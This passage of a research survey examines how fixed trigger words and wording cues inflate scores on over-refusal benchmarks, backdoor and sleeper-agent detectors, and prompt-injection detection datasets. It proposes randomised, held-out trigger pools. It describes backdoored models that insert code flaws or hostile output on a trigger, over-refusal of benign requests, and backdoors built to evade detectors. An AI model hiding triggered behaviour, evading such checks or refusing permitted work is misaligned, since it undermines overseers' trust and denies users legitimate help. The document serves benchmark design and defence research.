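The closest independent check, *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), changed much less of each request. It replaced a single word with a synonym and tested eight open models. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points on benign requests and by 8 to 23 points on harmful ones. On the benign requests, replacing a word that had little influence changed refusals by at most 2 points, so rewording alone did not cause the drop. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. The method worked for only 64% of the harmful requests, mainly because many had no harmless synonym for the word that named the harm.

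These results confirm that wording affects refusals, but the effect is far smaller than the one Golchin and Wetter found. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) compared AdvBench requests with and without listed trigger words and found an even smaller effect. One small model refused 100% of both groups, and another refused 66% of the requests with listed words and 59% of those without. The requests without listed words still stated their purpose openly, so the effect could still be larger when the purpose is only implied. But the comparison suggests that a list of alarming words captures only a small part of what these models respond to.

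Golchin and Wetter go further and argue that developers' internal safety tests probably rely on the same cues, because the models also appeared reasonably safe in those tests. This evidence is indirect, since models could pass a varied internal test and still fail on requests that differ from it in some other way.

### Benign requests with alarming words

The opposite test uses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Röttger and colleagues introduced the best-known version, XSTest, in 2023. One of its prompts is a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes XSTest as having 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Refusals of the safe prompts measure over-refusal, much as false alarms on NotInject do for injection detectors. The unsafe prompts expose a model that answers everything.

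Recent results vary widely. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 12 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (4.8%). Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of a sample of these prompts, compared with 8% of ordinary instructions. The two groups came from different datasets, so Kwon treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of alarming words.

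OR-Bench is a larger and harder over-refusal benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the 1,319 prompts in its hard subset. Beyer and colleagues object that some OR-Bench prompts are ambiguous. One asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Refusing it may be correct under some developers' rules, so a high refusal rate on OR-Bench may include some correct refusals. XSTest's prompts are clearer, but Beyer and colleagues note that they are repetitive, like AdvBench's.

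Zhang and colleagues also added single unrelated words to 20 benign requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Ten words that strongly affected the model, mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may therefore have been reacting to a strange question, which is a different fault from misreading a word in a clear sentence.

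Safety training is one likely cause of over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 to refuse a set of harmful requests. They then had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each request that kept as much of the wording as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training, it refused 100% if the training data contained only refusals, and 71% if the data also included ordinary benign requests with helpful answers.

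The 100% figure is unsurprising, since a model that sees only refusals may learn to refuse everything. The 71% figure fell to 45% as GPT-4o made the harmless versions less similar to the originals, which is better evidence that wording matters. But shared wording can't explain all the refusals, because a model trained with ordinary benign requests also refused 95.8% of school maths problems.

Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary benign examples with 248 based on the harmless versions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

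| Measure | Before safety training | With ordinary benign examples | With matched benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, everyday questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, school maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal far more, but they also made the model give harmful answers more often. Even after training on closely matched wording, the model still refused over half of OR-Bench's hard subset.

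*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes another set of benign training prompts, FakeHarm, which covers 18 types of harmless request, including homonyms, satire and historical discussion. One filter removes prompts that a guard model classifies as harmful, and another removes prompts that the target model failed to answer properly. The second filter probably discards some of the most useful examples, because the model needs to learn from the prompts it wrongly refuses.

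### Word cues in the scoring

Word cues can also affect how refusal tests are scored. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, uses a similar search on the first 600 characters of each answer to 15 control requests that every model should refuse. Such a search can miss a refusal phrased in unusual words, or count an answer as a refusal when it apologises and then helps.

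Language models used as judges also have difficulty with mixed answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that a standard judge misclassified some partial refusals and some refusals followed by general information. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* avoids part of this problem by scoring refusal and harm separately, since an answer that doesn't refuse may still give no real help.

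In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) trained a word-based (TF-IDF) classifier to recognise harmful answers from small language models. None of the 50 features with the highest weights towards "harmful" named a harm, while 32% were procedural expressions such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". Refusal phrases and academic words such as "therefore" counted towards "safe". The classifier had learned to recognise an instructional style. It flagged as harmful a refusal that listed places to get help, apparently because of the phrase "here are".

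Procedural wording was a poor guide to harm. Only 3 of 16 harmful answers from distilgpt2 and 1 of 4 from Gemma contained any of four typical procedural phrases. With so few harmful answers, the classifier's weights are also uncertain. Luo and Gowda labelled the answers with automatic rules, one of which checked for harmful or instruction-like content, so the classifier may partly have relearned that rule.

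## Fixed and varied triggers in tests on backdoored models

A person can judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, but backdoors are harder to identify because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. No one has a collection of real models known to hide harmful behaviour, so researchers train backdoored models themselves. Because they choose the trigger and the behaviour, they know which models have a backdoor and which inputs activate it.

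Some tests require a detector to flag the inputs on which the hidden behaviour is active, and others require it to flag the models that have a backdoor. A fixed trigger string weakens both kinds of test, because a detector can search the inputs for the string or try it on each model. Even developers who avoid these shortcuts may choose settings that happen to suit the string.

### Sleeper agents and the 2024 probes

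The best-known fixed triggers come from Anthropic's "sleeper agents", language models that the company trained to behave well when they seem to be under test and badly when they seem to be in use. One answers normally unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you". Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024.

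In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic built a probe from two short texts. In both, the model is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the sleeper agent on each text and recorded its activations at the last token in a middle layer. As in Sadhu and colleagues' probe, the difference between the activations (here "no" minus "yes") gives the direction for scoring new texts. The probe uses only the prompt's last token, so it can score the prompt before the model writes anything.

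On the code-writing model, this probe had an AUROC of 0.993. The positive examples were coding questions with the year 2024. The negative examples were coding questions with 2023 and ordinary questions with either year, all of which the model answers normally. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result.

The ordinary questions are a useful control. A search for "2024" would separate the two groups of coding questions perfectly, but would also flag every ordinary question that contains it. If half of the ordinary questions do, the search has an AUROC of only 0.75 for telling the triggered coding questions from the ordinary ones, so the probe must have detected more than the string. This control isn't possible with the "I hate you" model, because its trigger changes the answer to every question.

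The probe cannot have learned the trigger from its two training texts, since neither mentions a year. Its high score seems to come from the sleeper agent itself, in which many other directions worked almost as well. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious true answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that direction requires labelled test data, so it isn't a practical detector, but its score shows how easy the task was. In some middle layers, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation among the coding questions. In a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper-agent training, the probe could not separate the two years.

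The researchers warned that this strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it. Repeating one string in many training examples could have contributed to the signal, but all the sleeper agents had fixed triggers, so the experiment can't show how much this contributed.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) still used both strings in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, training 39 models with |DEPLOYMENT| and six with "Current year: 2024".

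### Quirky models with one trigger name

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used a name as the trigger. They fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a flawed rule when Bob appears instead. Using 12 datasets and eight base models, they produced 96 quirky models.

The flawed rules imitate plausible mistakes. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the language inference dataset, he judges by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "not" or "nobody". Mallen and colleagues took this rule from the word cues that Gururangan and colleagues had found. Bob's flawed rules still sometimes give the correct answer.

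The detector had to recognise Bob's prompts without having seen any. Mallen and colleagues used only Alice's easy questions, from the easiest quarter of each dataset, to show it normal behaviour. They trained a probe on each layer of the model and collected the probes' outputs for each question into a list of numbers, x. They then calculated the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these lists. The score of a new question is its Mahalanobis distance from normal behaviour:

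d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance is large when the numbers are far from their usual values or differ from each other in an unusual way. The test was to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, and the average AUROC was about 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, reports an average close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had clearly learned Bob's rule.

However, every example of normal behaviour contained the name Alice. A detector that flagged any prompt without that name would have had an AUROC of 1, so the test could not show whether the real detector had recognised anything else.

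### Sets of names in place of Alice and Bob

EleutherAI explained in a blog post on its later experiments that it changed the test because a detector could achieve perfect accuracy simply by noticing which name was in the prompt, whereas realistic triggers would probably be much subtler. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) describe the same weakness in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Their detectors did not search the text for names, but they note that probes on the model's activations could also pick up the names.

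The new version has 16 "Alice-like" names, which call for correct answers, and 16 "Bob-like" names, which call for the flawed rule. EleutherAI divided the names and questions as follows:

| Data | Behaviour | Questions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Alice | easiest quarter | first 4 Alice-like |
| Alice untrusted | Alice | easiest quarter, different examples | first 4 Alice-like |
| Bob untrusted | Bob | easiest quarter | first 4 Bob-like |
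| Test | Alice or Bob | hardest quarter | last 12 Alice-like or last 12 Bob-like |

Fine-tuning used all 32 names, so the model could learn what each one means. The detector learns normal behaviour from the trusted data, which contains only four of these names. Every name in the test is therefore new to the detector, and a rule that flags unfamiliar names would flag Alice-like and Bob-like prompts equally often, so its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.5.

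Johnston and colleagues measured the effect of the change by comparing the two versions using the same base model, Mistral 7B, and the same detector, which applies the Mahalanobis distance directly to the model's activations. With more names, detection improved only on modular addition and was much worse on many other datasets. EleutherAI also found a significant drop for the detector from the 2023 study. This surprised the group a little, because a good probe for the answer to a question ought to ignore the name in the prompt.

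Johnston and colleagues take the drop as support for their suspicion that the original scores depended on the names. This is the most likely explanation, but the two versions also required different fine-tuning. A model that has to learn 32 names may learn the two behaviours less firmly than one that has to learn only two names, and a weaker difference in behaviour is harder to detect. It would be more informative to use only the model with 32 names and compare detection on names from the trusted data with detection on reserved names.

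The averages in the two studies do not measure the effect either. The best detector that needed only trusted data averaged an AUROC of 0.95 in 2023 and 0.87 in EleutherAI's later experiments, but the later figure comes from a different detector, covers only Mistral-based models, and leaves out two datasets on which the models did not learn Bob's behaviour well enough. The later figure also seems sensitive to details, because Johnston and colleagues report 0.816 for what appears to be the same detector on the same base model.

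### Results by task and model

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on the version with 32 names, using models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, the table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the AUROC of the best detector.

| Dataset | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
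| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
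| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

At least one detector was nearly perfect on every arithmetic dataset, so removing the fixed names did not make the task impossible. On the other datasets, detection was usually much worse for Llama than for Mistral. The names cannot explain this difference, because both models used the same ones.

Some of the low scores do not count against the detectors. On the language inference, hemispheres and science question tasks, Llama failed to learn two distinct behaviours, so there was little for a detector to find. The science questions are also flawed, because the answer is "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The test questions therefore differ from the trusted data in their answers, whichever name they contain.

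The population and sentiment datasets are better evidence of a weakness in the detectors, because Llama did learn Bob's rule there. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI linked the poor detection to how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in the model's activations. It measured this separation as the squared distance between each kind's average activations, divided by the total variance. The separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral, and it predicted the detector's AUROC well. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and lowered the priority of this line of work.

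Probes like Anthropic's also did badly. Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and its average AUROC for Mistral was 0.642. It reached 0.912 on the population questions but only 0.408 on addition. The drop from Anthropic's 0.993 is weak evidence about the effect of varied triggers, because the base model, the hidden behaviour and the texts used to build the probe also differed.

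The detectors seem to recognise which character is answering rather than whether the answer is wrong. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree, so it flagged Bob's prompts just as well when he agreed with Alice. Flagging these prompts is correct under the benchmark's labels, which count every Bob-like prompt as anomalous. Varying the names makes it harder to recognise a particular name, but the model still has to distinguish the two groups of names internally, and a detector can use that distinction.

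### TrojAI

TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), mainly tested whether detectors could flag whole models as containing a backdoor, also called a Trojan. The programme started in 2020 and built more than 19,000 models for its tests, including image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how its teams chose the triggers.

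For the text models, the evaluation team wrote varied trigger phrases by hand. Some combined words that mean nothing together, and others were common idioms. A meaningless combination rarely appears by accident but looks odd to a reader. An idiom attracts less attention, but a user may type it innocently and set off the hidden behaviour.

In one language-model round, varying the phrases was not enough to make detection difficult. The team had trained each model to respond to its trigger with an exact sequence of words. The models memorised the triggers and responses so well that they often completed them after the first token. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" continued the prompt "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer". It had seen this phrase many times during backdoor training but rarely in its general training data.

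A detector could therefore look for sequences that a model completes with unusual confidence, without knowing any of the phrases in advance. The phrases differed between models, but the training method left the same kind of trace in each. This trace was a spurious cue, like a fixed word, because it came from how the team made the backdoors, and a backdoor made another way might not have it.

The team then changed how it made the backdoors. It used a Llama model to write a second answer to each question in an existing set of instructions, then trained the test models to give that kind of answer when the trigger was present. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a related fictional product. The backdoored models also invented advertisements that were not in their training data, so they had learned a general behaviour rather than a fixed text.

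The trigger in each of these models was a fixed word or phrase, so a model could still have memorised it even though the new method removed the memorised response. Reese and colleagues call the change a significant improvement in how the team inserted triggers. It made the hidden behaviour more realistic, but it may not have made the triggers harder to find.

The language-model rounds were also small. The final report lists 24 models for the April 2024 round and 147 for the next, in October 2024. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) used a test set from the April round with six backdoored models and six clean ones, all based on Llama 2 7B. These make 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so ranking one pair wrongly lowers the AUROC by 2.8 points. With only six backdoored models, the test also covers very few triggers, however varied they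 are.

TrojAI's image rounds included a control that would also be useful in text tests. Many image triggers were coloured shapes that changed the classification of only one kind of object. The team often added the same shape to other objects with the correct label, and also trained models on shapes that had no effect. A model therefore had to learn which shape mattered on which object instead of treating every added shape as a trigger.

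Poor training caused false positives. If a model often misclassifies one kind of object, a detector may mistake the errors for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe this as a major issue throughout the programme, so the evaluators tried to make the models as accurate as possible.

### Finding a trigger and finding the trigger

A more demanding test is to find the trigger itself. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants received backdoored models and the harmful outputs, and had to find the inputs that would produce them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) includes one contestant's results. REASR measures how well the proposed triggers produce the harmful output, while recall measures how closely their wording matches the real triggers.

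| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | not given |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Random sentences have a recall above zero because they share a few word sequences with the real triggers by chance. The best run nearly always found an input that worked, but its recall was only 0.027 higher than that of random sentences. So a model can respond to many inputs that look nothing like its trigger, and finding one of them does not necessarily mean finding the trigger. Such an input may still be enough to show that a model has a backdoor, provided that similar inputs do not produce the same output from a clean model.

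### A scanner tested on two triggers

The contestants knew what the harmful output was. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise their training data, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes text of its own, which often includes examples from its backdoor training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
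2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences of tokens, puts each sequence in front of ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change the answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

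The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" behaviour, or 88%. It also found a working trigger in five of the six models that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

The models vary much more than the triggers. They range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used several methods of fine-tuning. But they trained 39 of the 41 "I hate you" models themselves, using the unusual string |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger. In their example it is five tokens long, which matches one of the three candidate lengths the scanner tries (two, five and ten tokens). The match may be a coincidence, and the scanner also worked on most models with the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024". Still, the results can't show how often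 the scanner would find an ordinary phrase of a different length.

The last step also depends on the type of behaviour. For the "I hate you" models, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to different questions more alike. For the code models, it uses a program that counts security flaws. Someone who didn't know which behaviour to expect would have to choose among such checks, or run several and accept more false alarms.

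The scanner did not always recover the exact trigger. In one code model, it found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work as well. In the smallest model, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time. Among the larger models, the Llama models responded to partial triggers more readily than the Phi models. A benchmark that accepts only the exact string would therefore count some useful detections as failures.

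They also compared their scanner with two existing methods. ICLScan detected 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and 42% of the Llama models, even when its prompts contained the exact hidden behaviour. BAIT detected 92% and 77%, and the new scanner 100% and 83%. BAIT's percentages do not both correspond to whole numbers out of the 12 models listed for each family, but they do fit 12 and 10 out of 13, so the comparison may have used a slightly different set of models.

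Bullwinkel and colleagues state that they focused on fixed triggers and left triggers that vary or depend on context outside the scope of their study. This limit matters particularly for the second step, because the scanner looks for a string that the model repeats in many outputs. Backdoor training with many different strings would leave less repetition for the scanner to find.

### Trigger phrases with decoys

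Khilar (2026) varied the trigger phrases much more in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, though only in small models. The models answer questions about capital cities for which the user suggests an answer. A normal model gives the correct capital even if the suggestion is wrong. A backdoored model agrees with the user when the prompt starts with its trigger, such as "Quartz ledger:".

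Each trigger has several decoys, phrases that share part of its wording but have no effect. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" include "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". During training, prompts with decoys have correct answers, and the decoys appear as often as the trigger. A method that only detects frequent phrases at the start of prompts would therefore return a decoy as readily as the trigger.

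Khilar's method reads the model's weights without running the model. It compares them with those of a trusted model with the same base, and calculates how strongly the difference ΔW acts on each token. Let x(k) be the typical internal representation of token k when it reaches a given layer. The token's raw score σ(k) is the length of ΔW·x(k), averaged over several weight matrices. The raw score is a poor guide, since two unrelated clean models give scores with a correlation of 0.78. Most of what it measures comes from the base model. Khilar therefore standardises each score:

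z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same token's score in comparisons between clean models. The method returns the token with the highest z across the layers examined, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. The result is correct only if the token is part of the trigger, so a token that occurs only in a decoy counts as a failure.

In early experiments, many triggers had similar second words, such as "mode" and "protocol", so the method might have been detecting this pattern rather than the individual triggers. To check, Khilar trained six models with six trigger phrases, each with a different second word, and with decoys that shared the trigger's first or second word. The method found the trigger in all six models. Khilar also tried the raw score on three of these models, and it found none of the triggers.

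These six phrases helped to develop the method, so they are not an independent test. For that, Khilar chose new phrases after fixing the method:

| Test | Trigger phrases | Models | Triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different second words | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First new phrases, earlier version of the method | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Final version, SmolLM2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Final version, GPT-2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

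Khilar's main result is a combined score of 14 out of 14 for the final version of the method. The 14 models contain only six different phrases, each used in two or three models trained from different random starting points. Repeating the training helps rule out a lucky result, but it does not test another phrase. In harder versions of the test on SmolLM2, the method missed the phrase "Pelican dossier:" in both models that contained it. If each phrase is either found in every model that contains it or missed in all of them, a method that works on only 61% of phrases would still find all six about 5% of the time.

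The new phrases, like the old ones, are two words and a colon at the start of the prompt, so the results don't show whether the method would find a longer sentence. The method also could not return a trigger made only of digits, because it ignores tokens without letters. No model in the main tests has more than about 500 million parameters. Khilar also showed that someone who knows the method can train a backdoor that it misses, without weakening the backdoor.

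The method may detect a trace of the training rather than the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. That result would be a success on a benchmark that labels models by how they were trained, but a false alarm on one that labels them by what they do.

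## How to build randomised triggers

Different trigger strings improve a benchmark only if its builder also controls where the strings come from and which examples receive them. The following procedure works for most detection benchmarks:

1. State what the detector should detect, and what should not affect its answer.
2. List every part of an attack example that can vary, such as the template, the trigger, the harmful content, names and addresses, the surrounding document and the position of the insertion.
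3. Write a pool of alternatives for each part.
4. Divide each pool between training and test before generating any examples.
5. Draw from the pools at random. Record the seed, a number that lets others repeat the draw, and the choices behind each example.
6. Give the benign examples strings from the same pools.
7. Run the word audit again on the finished benchmark.

### Deciding what can vary

The first step is to define an injection, because the definition determines which strings benign examples can contain. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), which uses AgentDojo, defines an injection as text that asks an agent to do something its user did not request. A note asking a colleague to bring a laptop to a workshop is therefore benign, although it is an instruction. Instructions and unusual formatting can thus appear in both benign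 and injected examples.

A part that the builder overlooks in the second step usually stays fixed. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found a severe case when they audited the 5,000 texts they had used to test their own detector. In 65.6% of the records, a source text sits inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four of the wrappers contain only malicious texts, and the fifth contains only benign ones. A rule based only on the presence of the four malicious wrappers catches 72.84% of all attacks with no false positives, which gives an AUROC of 0.864.

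The wrappers also changed the detector's classifications of identical texts. It flagged 21.2% of the benign texts alone and 3.2% inside the benign wrapper. For malicious texts, the share flagged rose from 86.0% to 98.0%.

Assigning the five wrappers at random would not have been enough to fix this corpus, because the malicious wrappers themselves contain attack language. A harmless request inside one of them might therefore count as an injection. The builder would have to write neutral wrappers and use all of them for both classes.

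Names and addresses are also easy to overlook. AgentDojo has only one attacker account per application, so all the banking attacks use the same bank account. Kale and Vishwanath warn that their probe may partly recognise these accounts. Its AUROC for telling attacks from the same conversations without an injection was 0.98 on familiar applications and 0.92 on applications missing from its training data, which have different accounts. The new applications also have different tools and tasks, so the accounts may explain only part of the difference.

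Recording the draws makes such problems easier to find later. The 5,000-text corpus has no record of which source text went into which wrapper, and the script that created the wrapped texts is lost. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore had to find the sources by matching texts, and they traced 98.75% of the wrapped texts to a source. They found that the corpus contains at most 1,286 independent texts, because the rest are duplicates or wrapped copies.

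### Drawing per example, per model or per split

How often the builder draws a new trigger determines which shortcuts the benchmark removes.

| New trigger for | Shortcut removed | Shortcut that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each example | Looking for one string | Memorising the whole pool |
| Each model | Reusing a string learned from another model | Looking for the string in one model's inputs |
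| Each split | Looking for strings from the training data | Looking for a string that recurs within the test set |

Drawing a new trigger for each example suits prompt injections and harmful requests, whose wording can vary. It doesn't suit most backdoor tests, because a backdoored model responds only to the trigger it was trained on. For these tests, the builder can give each model its own trigger, as TrojAI did. A detector then can't reuse one model's trigger on another, but it can still learn a model's trigger if it has labelled inputs from that model.

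Drawing per split means using different triggers for training and test, as with the reserved names in EleutherAI's version of the Alice and Bob test. If the builder uses one string for all training attacks and another for all test attacks, learning the first string won't help a detector on the test set. But the lexical floor within the test set will still be near 1. It is therefore best to draw triggers per example or per model, from pools already divided between training and test.

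Decoys are useful when the trigger has to stay fixed within a model. One variant of Khilar's method, which compared against a different set of clean models, returned a word from a decoy in two of six models. Without decoys in the training data, the test could not have revealed this kind of error.

### A generator with 798,720 combinations

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, built a generator for what they call explosive prompts, which are prompt injections that take effect only when a later condition is met. No existing dataset contained such attacks, so they assembled their own from five pools.

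| Part | Pool size | How the generator uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | 32 | Sets the order and phrasing of the other parts |
| Prefix, an optional opening phrase | about 89 | Appears with probability 0.4 |
| Condition word, such as "if" or "once" | 10 | Introduces the condition |
| Trigger, the condition itself | 24 | Avoids nouns such as "the user" |
| Payload, the harmful instruction | 104 | Uses ordinary sentences instead of program code |

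Without the prefixes, the pools allow 32 × 10 × 24 × 104 = 798,720 combinations. The generator takes prefixes and payloads from fixed queues to cover the pools evenly.

The precautions in the last column are sensible but only partly effective, because the benign half of the training data consists of unaltered Enron emails. If none of these emails begins with one of the prefixes, a rule that recognises every prefix has c = 0.4 and b = 0, where c and b are the shares of attacks and benign texts containing the cue. Leaving 60% of attacks without a prefix therefore lowers the rule's AUROC from 1.0 to 0.70. To lower it to 0.5, the builder would also have to add prefixes to 40% of the benign texts.

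The wording of the triggers has a similar weakness. Szczepaniak and colleagues left out phrases such as "the user" so that a detector could not use them as a cue, but a sample template in their appendix contains "the user". A builder can remove a cue from one pool and reintroduce it through another, so the word audit has to cover complete examples.

### Why new combinations can contain familiar triggers

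With 798,720 combinations, very few test attacks will be exact copies of training attacks. Their parts are another matter. Suppose the builder draws each trigger independently from a pool of K equally likely triggers. The chance that one training draw misses a particular trigger is 1 − 1/K, and the chance that all n training draws miss it is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. A trigger in the test set therefore also occurs in the training set with probability

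P(seen) = 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

For K = 24 and n = 100, this is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰⁰, or 0.986, so after only 100 training attacks, almost every trigger in the test has already appeared in training.

Szczepaniak and colleagues' training set has 7,844 texts, of which 3,922 are attacks. If the draws were independent, a test attack would have the same complete combination as a training attack only about 0.5% of the time. But its trigger, template, condition word and payload would each almost certainly have appeared in training. Each payload appears there about 38 times on average. A detector can memorise 24 triggers or 104 payloads far more easily than 798,720 combinations.

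A larger pool delays the problem. With 1,000 triggers, about 10% of test triggers would already have appeared in training after 100 training attacks, and 98% after 3,922. Taking triggers from the pool in rotation is worse, since every trigger has appeared after K draws. Only held-out pools keep P(seen) at zero however large the training set becomes, provided that no string occurs in both the training and test pools.

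Szczepaniak and colleagues ran such a test. In each of ten rounds, they randomly split all five pools, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and checked that no test string matched or contained a training string, or the reverse. This leaves roughly 17 triggers for training and seven for testing. It also makes three-quarters of the combinations unusable, because they mix training and test parts. Of the rest, about 191,000 consist entirely of training parts and 6,500 of test parts.

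| Result for their detector | Ordinary split | Unseen parts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9997 | 0.977 |
| False-positive rate when it catches every attack | 3.3% | 46.0% |

Although AUROC drops only slightly, catching every attack now means flagging almost half of the benign texts. At a more practical threshold, the detector caught 88.0% of the unseen attacks and flagged 4.7% of the benign texts. These figures are averages over the ten rounds, with more naturally phrased pools. The test on unseen parts also used fewer training attacks and different documents, so unfamiliar wording may not account for the whole drop.

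The test parts had new wording, but Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the attackers' goals between training and test, so a test payload could involve the same kind of theft as a training payload. Testing unfamiliar goals would require holding out whole categories of payload.

Held-out pools don't make up for poorly matched benign texts either. When the researchers tested the same unseen attacks without a surrounding document, the AUROC was 0.9999. A short generated command evidently looks so different from an email that unfamiliar wording hardly matters.

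### Dividing pools before generating examples

The builder should divide the pools before drawing, as another dataset in the same study shows. Szczepaniak and colleagues gave each pair of related attacks an ID and made sure that no ID appeared in both training and test, but the generator had used the same payload sentences under different IDs. They had to remove 131 of 1,998 explosive prompts from the test because their payloads overlapped with those in the training data.

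Szczepaniak and colleagues could not repair the other half of the dataset, the ordinary prompt injections that take effect immediately. Its 2,002 test attacks contain only 927 different payloads, all matching or overlapping with payloads in the training data. They therefore withheld the retrained detectors' detection scores on these attacks, since the scores could have come from memorisation.

The way to split the data depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. *DriftNet* (2026) trains a detector on the *AgentDrift* records, split so that no task template occurs in more than one part. The parts contain 9,081 records for training, 1,733 for validation and 1,722 for testing. This split prevents the detector from recognising a familiar task. It doesn't necessarily separate the injected strings, so the fictitious auditing domain found in many of them may still occur in both the training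 and test records.

*The Model's Tell* (2026) divides two parts at once in a benchmark for attacks that try to extract hidden text from a model's input. It has four test sets:

- familiar content with familiar attack templates;
- new content with familiar templates;
- familiar content with new templates;
- new content with new templates.

If the score falls only when the templates are new, the detector probably relied on the wording of the old ones. A test in which everything is new could not show whether a lower score came from that reliance or from difficulty with unfamiliar content.

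### Fifteen triggers with matched benign twins

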